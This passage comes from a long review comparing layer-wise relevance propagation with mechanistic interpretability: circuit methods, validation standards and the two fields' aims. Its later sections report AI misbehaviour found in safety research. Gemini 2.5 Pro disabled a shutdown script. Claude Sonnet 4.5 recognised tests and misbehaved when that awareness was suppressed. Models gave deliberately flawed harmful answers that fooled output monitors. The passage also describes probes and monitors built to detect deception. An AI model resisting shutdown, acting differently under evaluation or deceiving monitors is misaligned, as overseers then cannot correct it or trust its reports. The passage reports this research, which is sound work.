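| Attention weights | Ordinary gradient in the experiments | Fixed | Fixed |
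| Activation function in the MLP | Multiplier fixed | Multiplier fixed | Transcoder replaces the MLP |
| Product inside the MLP | Half to each factor | Half to each factor | Transcoder replaces the MLP |
| Error terms | Only with sparse autoencoders | Only with sparse autoencoders | Always |

The three agree fully only on normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues don't need to split products equally, because the transcoder replaces the whole MLP and fixing the attention weights leaves no other products. In exchange, they have to train the transcoder and accept error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In one of their examples, an obscured request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

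Their method for simplifying the graph also resembles LRP. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. For each node, they divide the absolute size of each incoming edge by the total for all incoming edges, which gives each source a share. To find a node's influence, they multiply the shares along each path from it to the output and add up the products. Passing shares backwards layer by layer gives the same result, and this is LRP's procedure with the signs removed.

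The small network with neurons A and B shows the effect of ignoring signs. A contributes 6 to the output and B contributes −2, so their shares of the influence are 0.75 and 0.25. Input 1 provides two thirds of A's activation and none of B's, while input 2 provides the rest of A's and all of B's. Both inputs therefore have an influence of 0.5. Ordinary LRP gives them relevances of 4 and 0, because the two effects of input 2 cancel. In 2015, Bach's team gave shares based on absolute size as an example of a misleading explanation. These shares are less of a problem for Ameisen and colleagues, who use them only to decide which nodes to keep, since a node whose effects cancel may still belong in the circuit.

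Anthropic's researchers do not present any of this as LRP. They trace the fixed attention weights to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper from the company. They say their graphs follow essentially the same logic as those of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, whose work on transcoders is also the source of CircuitLens's formula. Anthropic's review of related work covers attribution patching and the methods that followed it, but does not mention LRP by name.

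Ali's team published the same treatment of attention in 2022. They wanted relevance to stay constant from layer to layer, whereas the Anthropic researchers wanted to separate what an attention head moves from why it attends where it does. The two groups fixed the same quantity within about a year for unrelated reasons, which is good evidence that two separate lines of research met. An independent invention of LRP would be stronger evidence, since holding a factor constant is a common way to simplify a calculation. Nanda also connects the two lines, having co-authored both the transcoder paper and RelP.

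### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, who developed the RelP calculation at the same time as the Berlin team, used it to question whether circuits need sparse features. They found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by treating the entries of an MLP's output as neurons. An MLP expands its input into a long list of neuron activations, then compresses that list into the shorter output that it adds to the residual stream. The entries of the long list are a more natural unit because the activation function acts on each of them separately, and using them made circuits about 100 times smaller.

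They mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Even with the better choice of neurons, integrated gradients still produced somewhat larger circuits from neurons than from sparse features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP needed one backward pass where integrated gradients needed ten. The findings also held broadly on two Gemma 2 models, and on Llama when the researchers used single sentences instead of pairs. With single sentences the baseline is zero, so a hidden neuron's score is its LRP relevance.

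Arora and colleagues also proved, using a theorem by Euler, that an MLP that multiplies two activations doubles the relevance unless the gradient is halved, as the AttnLRP team had shown for products in general. They then scaled the connections between neurons. If neuron $s$ contributes $\text{RelP}_{s \to t}$ to the activation of neuron $t$, they define the flow along that edge as

$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}}{a_t}\,\text{RelP}_t$$

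In the small network, input 1 contributes 2 of A's activation of 3, and A's score is 6, so the flow is 2/3 × 6 = 4. This is the basic LRP rule, and 4 is also the message that CRP passes from A to input 1, so the two sides compute the same thing, at least for this quantity. Arora and colleagues introduce the flow to make the weights in a circuit easier to interpret.

RelP's performance advantage is less consistent. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of circuit-finding methods, the components are whole attention heads and MLPs. The score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as a version of attribution patching that scores edges with plain gradients. It was better on the harder set of science questions (0.15 against 0.18) but worse on the easier set (0.15 against 0.11)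 and on another multiple-choice task (0.11 against 0.09). The RelP figure was also the best of several variants. Arora and colleagues nevertheless call it the best-performing method on the benchmark. A safer reading is that LRP's coefficients help most with small units such as neurons, and that plain gradients can be good enough for edges between large ones.

To see whether neuron circuits are readable, the team repeated an Anthropic case study in which a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Anthropic had found in a different model with transcoder features. The groups included neurons for Texas and neurons that prepare the model to say a capital.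 For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The agreement with Anthropic's results is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups they were looking for. They also removed 12 neurons from their circuits manually and picked the strength of each intervention separately.

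In an appendix, Arora and colleagues describe another case of rediscovery. In 2019, researchers extended integrated gradients to hidden units and called the method "conductance". In 2024, a team working on circuits introduced an almost identical technique, apparently without knowing about conductance. Critics who complain that circuit research sometimes reinvents older explanation methods therefore have some support from within the field.

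### Tracing a feature back to the input

A circuit shows which components matter, but not what each one responds to. In a transformer, looking at where a component fires most strongly can mislead, because attention moves information between positions. By the later layers, a feature may fire on one word or image patch because of something elsewhere in the input.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) of Seoul National University dealt with this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* by starting LRP at the feature instead of the model's output. They trained sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer from the CLIP family. For each activation of a feature, they used AttnLRP's rules to pass relevance back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor. This method traced the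 activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the feature needed both the pills and a frowning face.

The researchers tested the method by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of relevance. The feature's activation recovered much faster than when they started with the patches where it was most active. AttnLRP also did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP. The researchers then checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that fired away from their cause were rare in the early layers and made up about 14% in layer 22. They call the method causal, and the test does change the input, but it doesn't show which attention heads carried the information.

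*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar step for neurons in language models. It uses RelP to find the neurons in a circuit, then measures how much each earlier token contributed to a neuron's activation, using gradient × input, and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. ADAG groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and a language model describes each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

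ADAG sorts units by what drives them, much as the Berlin group's PURE and CircuitLens do. It also considers their effect on the output, so it separates neurons that have the same causes but opposite effects. The ADAG paper calls RelP "a layerwise relevance propagation technique", so by 2026 some circuit researchers were using the Berlin group's name for the method as well as its calculation.

### Later uses and doubts

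People working at Anthropic have also used RelP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used it to draw attribution graphs made of neurons. Stepan Shabalin was in the company's fellowship programme and Mateusz Piotrowski is on its staff. Many nodes in these graphs seemed to match nodes in graphs made from transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined 13 public transcoders and counted the features whose encoder and decoder vectors both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. In the later layers, such features accounted for about half of all feature activations.

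Other evidence suggests that the remaining features are less dependable. When the researchers trained two transcoders from different random starting points, most of the features that both transcoders shared were copies of neurons. A model that kept only its strongest neurons, with one small trained correction, also predicted the original's output better than one that used transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. But transcoder features fired specifically on a chosen two-word phrase in 76% of cases, while neurons almost never did. Some transcoders also produced better attribution graphs than neurons when only 10 to 100 units per token could be active.

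These results help explain why LRP became useful to circuit researchers. Transcoders replace MLPs, so they remove the need for a rule for passing credit through them. Researchers who return to neurons must pass credit through the MLP's activation function and its products, and LRP already had rules for both. Shabalin and Piotrowski also cite the Berlin group's PURE and PRISM when they discuss how to split neurons with several meanings.

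Some doubts apply to all graphs of this kind. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention that adds 0.2 to the last score moves that feature into second place, so its activation rises from 0 to 3.1 and the activation of the feature it displaces drops to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection and leaves out both changes. Li found that switching off one feature changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five public pairs of autoencoders.

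A graph that repeated the selection predicted the new activations far better, reducing the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121 on one pair, but it was worse than the standard graph at predicting how the model's choice of verb would change. Li explains that the jumps in the autoencoder are larger than the change in the model itself. Keeping the selection fixed may therefore do little harm to predictions of the model's behavior, but the edges are a poor guide to what the next layer's features will do. Neurons have no such cut-off, so the problem doesn't carry over directly to neuron circuits, but RelP also assumes that whatever it holds fixed would stay fixed.

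Fixed attention weights cause a more serious gap. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Anthropic's graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku linked the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but didn't show that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues describe many cases in which this makes their graphs "essentially useless", and rank attention among the most important unsolved problems. The version of RelP that Arora and colleagues use has the same gap. AttnLRP offers one way to fill it, since its softmax rule sends relevance through the queries and keys that determine where a head attends.

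*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), from Kyungpook National University in South Korea, took up that part of AttnLRP. The method sends the vector for the chosen output word backwards through the model once and needs no second input. It borrows the HHI team's treatment of the softmax and uses adjustable weights that add up to 1 to divide credit between queries, keys and values, and between the two factors in an MLP's product. The equal split is therefore one possible setting. The team measured how well each method found the input words that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct relied on. Their method scored 74.8 on questions about short passages, against 72.4 for averaging the attention weights, and 30.2 on film reviews, against 11.9 for the best alternative. The comparison included gradients, attention weights and a recent decomposition method, but not AttnLRP.

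## Whether both sides accept the same proof

Relevance patching (RelP) brought LRP into circuit research, but researchers who use the same calculation can still disagree about what would show that its results are correct.

LRP researchers traditionally ask whether a method conserves relevance, whether a person can read the heatmap, and whether deleting the inputs it marks lowers the model's score. Arras and colleagues describe LRP as based on conservation, and Bakish and colleagues, who work outside Berlin, used the same standard to object to rules that leave out word positions.

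In the narrow technical sense, a mechanistic claim needs an intervention on an internal component that changes the output as predicted. Jafari and colleagues define the causal contribution of a component $n$ as

$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x')))) - L(M(x))\big]$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the second input and $L$ the number that summarises the model's answer. The "do", notation from the theory of causal inference, means that researchers set the component's value themselves. The formula describes activation patching, averaged over many pairs of inputs, so the TU Berlin team took the mechanistic test as the truth that an LRP score has to match.

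The two standards agree for sums but conflict for products. In the small network whose output is 2A − B, A's relevance of 6 is also the amount by which the output falls when researchers set A to 0. If the output is instead the product 2 × 3 = 6, AttnLRP gives each factor a relevance of 3, and the two scores add up to 6. But setting either factor to 0 lowers the output by 6, so the two effects add up to 12. No pair of scores can sum to the output and also match the effect of removing each factor.

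The equal split does match the effect of an intervention one step further back. Suppose both factors come from one earlier neuron with an activation of 1, through weights of 2 and 3. The split assigns that neuron 3 + 3 = 6, and switching it off lowers the output by 6. Plain gradient × input would assign it 12. This may help explain why RelP can predict patching effects in models that multiply activations together.

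### The evidence behind each method

The Berlin papers rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Method | Main evidence | Kind of evidence | Intervention inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | A user study | People's judgement | Switching off channels; copying in the activations of a plaster |
| PURE | Distances between image crops, measured with CLIP | Correlational, with another model as judge | None |
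| SemanticLens | Labels from CLIP, and people's ratings of neurons' images | Judged by another model and by people | Deleting 40 neurons, which barely reduced the fault |
| AttnLRP | Deleting words or pixels in order of relevance | Interventional, but on the input | Changing a few neurons in one small model |
| RelP | Agreement with activation patching | Interventional | Throughout |
| CircuitLens | Scores for descriptions of features | Mostly judged by another model | Steering single features, with weak effects |

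CRP's user study is stronger than most because the researchers trained both classifiers and knew which one relied on the border. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* reports that participants recognised that the border mattered in 89.1% of the cases where it did, but recognised that it didn't matter in only 72.6% of the others. All five methods in the study showed the same tendency, so people looking for a known fault in explanations sometimes find it when it isn't there.

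*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* includes a task in which participants picked the odd one out of three concepts, and the computed measures often did better than the participants. The paper suggests that the measures may be more reliable than people, but notes that paid online participants tend to hurry. If the measures are more reliable, agreement with such participants is a weak way to validate them.

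Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticise the usual way of describing features because it replaces one black box with "yet another black box LLM", but they also use a language model to score CircuitLens, relying on earlier findings that such scores track human ones. They say that grouping texts by meaning ignores the causal mechanism, but they infer their own circuits from contributions, without switching off the components. Of their four measures, only faithfulness involves changing the model. Because faithfulness scores were low, they propose intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead. They also concede that they can't validate the output words that WeightLens reads from a feature's weights.

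All six methods are mechanistic in the broad cultural sense, which covers interpretability research in general. They are also mechanistic in the broad technical sense, which covers any study of a model's internals, though AttnLRP qualifies only because it scores hidden neurons in addition to producing input heatmaps.

RelP fits the narrow technical sense best. CRP and AttnLRP meet it in part, through their experiments on channels and neurons. SemanticLens and CircuitLens barely meet it, and PURE does not. Kahardipraja and colleagues came closer than the original AttnLRP paper by using AttnLRP scores to choose attention heads and then switching those heads off. Even RelP only estimates the effect of an intervention, so a researcher who uses it still needs to patch components to test the estimate.

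In its narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" covers work from the mechanistic community, and Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by how their lead authors entered the field. By this test, none of the six papers clearly qualifies. RelP comes closest, since Nanda is a co-author and MATS supported the work, but its first author had already published on LRP with Montavon, Müller and Eberle.

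Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. None of the six methods provides such a path, and the work on induction heads explains only part of one.

The word "mechanistic" is a poor guide to the causal evidence in these papers. PURE opens its abstract with "mechanistic interpretability" and SemanticLens has "mechanistic" in its title, but both offer little causal evidence. Achtibat and colleagues did not use the word for AttnLRP, although they changed neurons and observed the effect. The HHI papers therefore give some support to the change-of-label account. RelP fits the account of two lines meeting, because the TU Berlin team adopted the other side's test along with its vocabulary.

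### Comparing LRP with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the simplest causal test of an explanation. Researchers remove one word or pixel, run the model again and record the change in its output:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Leave-one-out needs a run for every input feature, so a method that produced the same scores in one backward pass would be valuable. LRP does this in a purely linear model. In October 2025, Weiqiu You and colleagues in the United States and Japan published *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, which tests whether the two methods still agree when a model uses attention.

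They began with products. A network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying the 2 and the 3 first, or the 3 and the 4 first. With AttnLRP's equal split, the order changes the explanation:

| Order of multiplication | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function, so their different scores can't reflect different behaviour. The Shapley argument that justifies the two-factor split would give each of the three factors a score of 8 if applied to the whole product at once. The problem therefore comes from applying the rule step by step.

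To see whether this matters in a trained network, the researchers built two small attention models without softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The models shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the order made no difference. The scores' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both models but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency alone does not make a method accurate. The result does not carry over directly to ordinary transformers, because they have a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this reordering.

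The researchers examined the softmax separately, in BERT-base models trained to classify short film-review sentences (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB). They compared AttnLRP with Ali and colleagues' rule, which skips the softmax. As in the original AttnLRP tests, the deletion score in the table is the gap between the two deletion orders, and a higher score is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion score |
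|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Ali and colleagues' rule | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. On IMDB it made almost no difference, perhaps because words in longer texts repeat more of the same information. Skipping the softmax in only some layers improved agreement most when those were the middle and later layers.

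They offer two explanations. The first is that softmax produces even weights when all its inputs are equal, and LRP then spreads relevance over words that contributed nothing. This doesn't seem to fit AttnLRP, whose rule gives no relevance to a score of zero. The second is that the rule relies on a linear approximation around the current scores, which gives little information about the effect of removing a word. This fits better, since removing a word is a large change.

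The table also casts doubt on leave-one-out as the standard. Leave-one-out has lower deletion scores than both LRP methods, and on IMDB its scores are less than half as high as theirs. Redundancy is a likely reason. If a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" and either would be enough for a positive prediction, removing one changes little, so leave-one-out gives both words almost no credit. A method that credits both will disagree with leave-one-out and still do well when researchers delete many words in turn.

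The Berlin group does not seem to have replied. Arras and colleagues' grammar test on BERT-base had already favoured AttnLRP that February, so the best rule depends on the test, even for one architecture. The softmax criticism does not apply to Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, which skip the softmax.

You et al. tested only BERT and small models. They did not propose a replacement rule, though they suggest passing relevance through a whole attention block at once, which would remove the dependence on the order of steps inside it.

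### What replaces the original value

Leave-one-out also requires deciding how to treat a missing word. You et al. hid it from the attention heads, and they acknowledge that this can produce inputs unlike the model's training data. Activation patching involves a similar choice. In the network that computes 2A − B, replacing A's activation of 3 lowers the output by 4 if the new value is 1 and by 6 if it is 0. If A is also 3 on the second input, patching changes nothing.

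All three results are correct, but each measures A's effect relative to a particular alternative. In the indirect-object test, the paired prompts differ only in which person has which role. A component that only detects that a name should come next would have the same activation on both prompts and score zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it. RelP has the same limit because it multiplies its coefficients by the same difference in activation.

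### Sparse features under the same test

Mechanistic researchers don't always meet the narrow standard either. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that current work in the field rarely refers to causality, although the field's usual definition implies it. They added that sparse autoencoders, much like probes, need causal validation because both show what a layer's activations contain, not what the model does with them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a mechanistic paper, also argues that a causal claim about a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the result.

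*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an autoencoder that kept four features active at a time and scored perfectly on recovering known true features. The paper still classes this result as correlational. Its first attempt at steering, which means pushing a feature's activation up or down, went wrong. In one check, the matching unit pointed in the opposite direction to the true feature, so the code pushed it the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly 0.0, although the unit did have an effect. Interventions can therefore miss real causes if researchers set them up badly.

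Steering can also contradict a label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined features whose strongest examples were statements such as an AI model's disclaimers about itself. Steering them produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" voice in Gemma-2-2B. The usual check can miss this because it steers one feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found three features that could each substitute for the others. Suppressing one left unrelated tasks intact, while suppressing all three reduced the answers to placeholder text. Leave-one-out has the same problem with redundant words, and the result supports Golimblevskaia's suggestion of testing features in groups.

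Very strong steering can disrupt the model without showing much about what a feature represents. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), strongly negative settings for features with "coffee" in their labels sometimes produce strings of unrelated fragments. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that causal interpretations are often hard to falsify, because the evidence fits several of them and the effects vary between inputs.

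*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of scores and interventions. Researchers usually find a feature by checking how its activation varies with a behaviour over many prompts. Suppose a layer contains two numbers that are always equal on natural prompts, and the model uses only the second. The output correlates equally well with both, so a probe that reads the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it alone doesn't change the output. More prompts of the same kind can't reveal the mistake, because the two numbers are equal on those prompts too.

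Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a broad class of possible models, scores based only on activations and outputs do not determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect when the intervention moves activations in a direction that natural prompts don't cover. Gradients provide this information because they measure how the model responds in every direction around its current state. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate these effects with the calculation behind attribution patching.

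They tested it on 11 tasks with autoencoders for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of the cases that had an effect, while probes did so in 17% to 35%. The gap is partly due to the design, because the probes read only the last token and many features never fire there. For those features the probe predicts no change, which counted as an error.

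One example shows the practical drawback. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing the overall results.

The findings favour scores that follow the model's computation, as RelP's do, over labels based only on what activates a unit. But Guo and colleagues tested plain gradients, not LRP, and the estimates failed for most features when the team steered at five times the highest activation observed. They also say that a feature's effect under one intervention doesn't show whether it is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

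Their proof extends an argument about explanations of image classifiers from a 2020 paper that Müller co-wrote. The paper showed that someone can alter a classifier's explanations almost at will without changing its predictions on realistic images. Berlin researchers had therefore encountered the same problem in heatmaps several years before mechanistic researchers encountered it in sparse features.

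## Whether both sides want the same thing

The two sides can share a calculation and a standard of proof and still want the results for different purposes. Since 2023, Berlin researchers have mostly talked about audits, such as a hospital checking whether a skin classifier relies on the lesion or on the ruler beside it. Mechanistic researchers have mostly talked about dangerous behaviour in advanced AI, where a company might use an explanation to check whether its own model is lying. In 2025 each side also took up some of the other's work.

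### Audits, law and science in Berlin

In his essay for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Samek answers people who think nobody needs to understand AI to use it. They argue that patients take medicines nobody fully understands, and that good tests are enough. Samek replies that researchers tested AI models for years, but only by their scores, and that explanation methods then showed high-scoring models were relying on shortcuts. He adds that explainable models helped researchers discover a new structural class of antibiotics.

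Fraunhofer HHI gave similar reasons in the history it wrote for National AI Day. Researchers used CRP on a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and compared the network's concepts with brain regions that doctors already knew about. The institute also mentioned the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection law, and research on cancer, quantum chemistry and history.

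Both texts end by discussing control. Samek wants people to be able to send information back into a model, and his essay suggests steering language models so that they don't make up facts. But when mechanistic researchers talk about control, they often mean containing a model that might work against its developers.

*Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) gives a more technical statement of purpose. Przemyslaw Biecek, who works on explainable AI in Warsaw, and Samek divide the field into two cultures. BLUE explanations serve users, and the name takes its letters from responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics. RED explanations serve developers, who want to research, explore and debug. Suppose a model estimates the risk of dying from Covid-19 and decides who gets a vaccine first. A patient needs a simple reason for the decision, whereas a developer needs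 to find out where the model fails and what it has learned about a new disease.

Biecek and Samek think researchers have neglected the RED side. They complain that reviewers expect studies with ordinary users even when only developers will see the explanations, and they propose judging a method by whether it brings a measurable benefit. However, the HHI team continued such studies, recruiting online participants again to check SemanticLens.

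Samek and Biecek write that, for large language models, "understanding the model is needed to control the model". Their examples are a study that edited the facts stored in a language model and one by Nanda and others on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. So Samek was already counting mechanistic research as part of explainable AI in February 2024, although he and Biecek don't use the word "mechanistic" in their argument. They don't discuss catastrophic risk. They use "human alignment" to mean that models respect human values and don't discriminate or cheat, and they assign it to the BLUE side.

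Fraunhofer HHI still put users and society first when it announced an award in 2026 for a manifesto on "XAI 2.0". Samek wrote the manifesto with 26 other researchers. It sets out 28 open problems in nine groups, from explaining language models to effects on society. The institute gave healthcare, finance, food systems and disaster resilience as examples of sensitive uses.

### A call for algorithms from TU Berlin

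In *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) set the more ambitious goal of finding out which algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, language models learn and use. They propose building a library of small operations, such as copying a token, and working out how models combine them. They hope this will lead to models that learn from less data, produce lower emissions and comply more easily with safety rules.

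Their case study gave two Llama 3.1 models a description of connected rooms and asked whether a path was valid. Two textbook methods for such problems are breadth-first search, which checks every neighbouring room before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying another. The researchers treated each layer as one step and took the two rooms with the most similar internal vectors as the rooms visited. On average, the proportion of steps that matched in order was 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search, so the models seemed to follow neither.

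In the smaller model, the last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and to rooms on the wrong path in three. That suggests the model gradually homes in on the right route. But the match with search algorithms depends on assuming that each layer performs one step, and the researchers only observed attention and activations. Their programme includes switching components off, but they did not do that here.

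Eberle and colleagues (2025) say their programme overlaps with mechanistic interpretability but differs from it. They want to start with a candidate algorithm and test it, whereas mechanistic researchers often explore circuits without a hypothesis. They also doubt that AI systems can replace people in explaining other AI systems. That same year, Eberle nevertheless co-wrote PRISM, which uses a language model to describe neurons. Later in 2025, *AlgoTrace* grouped a model's internal representations to find small operations, then used those operations to steer the model.

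### Google DeepMind's change of aims

The mechanistic interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind says it does this work because it is "highly concerned about existential risks from AGI". These are threats to human survival or the long-term future from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The team wants to be able to tell whether a model that does something harmful was scheming or merely confused. It also wants monitors that use little compute and watch a model's activations for deception or sabotage while the model works. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. If future models reason in vectors instead of words, developers will lose that safeguard, and the team wants interpretability to provide a replacement, such as a translation back into ordinary language.

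Around the start of December 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its ultimate goal is still for AGI to go well. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a "proxy task" that stands in for it and can be measured on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

One of the DeepMind team's examples comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but it had become good at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The DeepMind team counts this as using a model's internals to control it, not to understand it.

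In another example, the team investigated a model's behaviour without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied.

Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders helped change the team's mind. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still finds autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but has made research on them a lower priority. It thinks the same lessons probably apply to transcoders.

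They say the new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability. They used to work only with methods that both looked inside a model and aimed at understanding, but now either is enough. Nanda had lowered his own expectations earlier. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the training programme's website, he has been more pessimistic about the ambitious version of the field since mid-2024. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple, boring and effective.

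Some readers of the announcement objected, and one argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so choosing projects by their expected impact would steer people away from deep discoveries. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, and says its own members disagree about how many. The change is also specific to Nanda's team. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the Claude Sonnet work, prefers to explore freely and use measurable tasks as a check at the end.

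The two sides partly swapped aims in 2025. The DeepMind team now judges methods by their practical benefit, as Biecek and Samek recommended in 2024. Meanwhile, Eberle's team called for a fuller account of how models compute. Golimblevskaia's team at HHI published new tools for interpreting transcoder features less than two months before DeepMind's researchers explained why they had turned away from such work.

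### Lie detectors from Fraunhofer HHI

Berlin researchers have also begun to study dishonest AI. Samek and Lapuschkin are among the nine co-authors on *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026). When asked for something harmful, some models wrote answers that sounded dangerous but contained subtle errors that made them useless. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tested, so safety benchmarks can make a model look easier to misuse than it is. Linear probes on the model's activations detected the dishonest answers reliably.

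Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), all four at HHI, then examined such probes more critically in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Their motivation is AI safety, and they cite models that pretend to share their developers' aims. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even when the model is playing a character who believes the statement. They reason that users see the same false claim either way.

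The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. With matching honest answers, this gave 8,916 responses, all checked by a person. At first, every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with the helpful assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt, and many probes then failed.

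Three further tests showed what the probes might be detecting in place of truth. Each sets truth against something that usually goes with it:

| What usually goes with truth | How the test reverses it |
|---|---|
| Being the likelier answer | Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely |
| Agreeing with the character's beliefs | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
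| Following instructions | Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one "[11]" |

Suppose a probe gives an answer 1 point for being true and 2 points for following instructions. If true answers in the training data always follow instructions and false ones never do, true answers score 3, false ones score 0, and the probe looks perfect. In the bracket test, the true answer scores 1 and the false one scores 2, so the probe picks the false answer.

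All eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. The new probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best. They built it after finding out why the others had failed, so a test designed by someone else would be stronger evidence.

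The fault resembles the one in the 2019 horse classifier, which scored well by detecting a watermark. The subject is new for the group, though, and it overlaps with DeepMind's. Both teams discuss the deception probes of Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and the same later evaluation of them. Lennart Bürger, the last author of the lie detector study, and Evgenii Kortukov, the second author of the dishonesty paper, are both on the staff list of Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, in a group still named Explainable Artificial Intelligence.

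### Counting words, co-authors and funders

Twenty papers with Berlin authors give a rough picture of how the group's vocabulary and subjects changed. Two are the position papers, and the rest are about explaining transformers or the insides of networks. The group publishes far more than this sample. The table lists each paper under the year it first appeared and counts words in its title and any subtitle.

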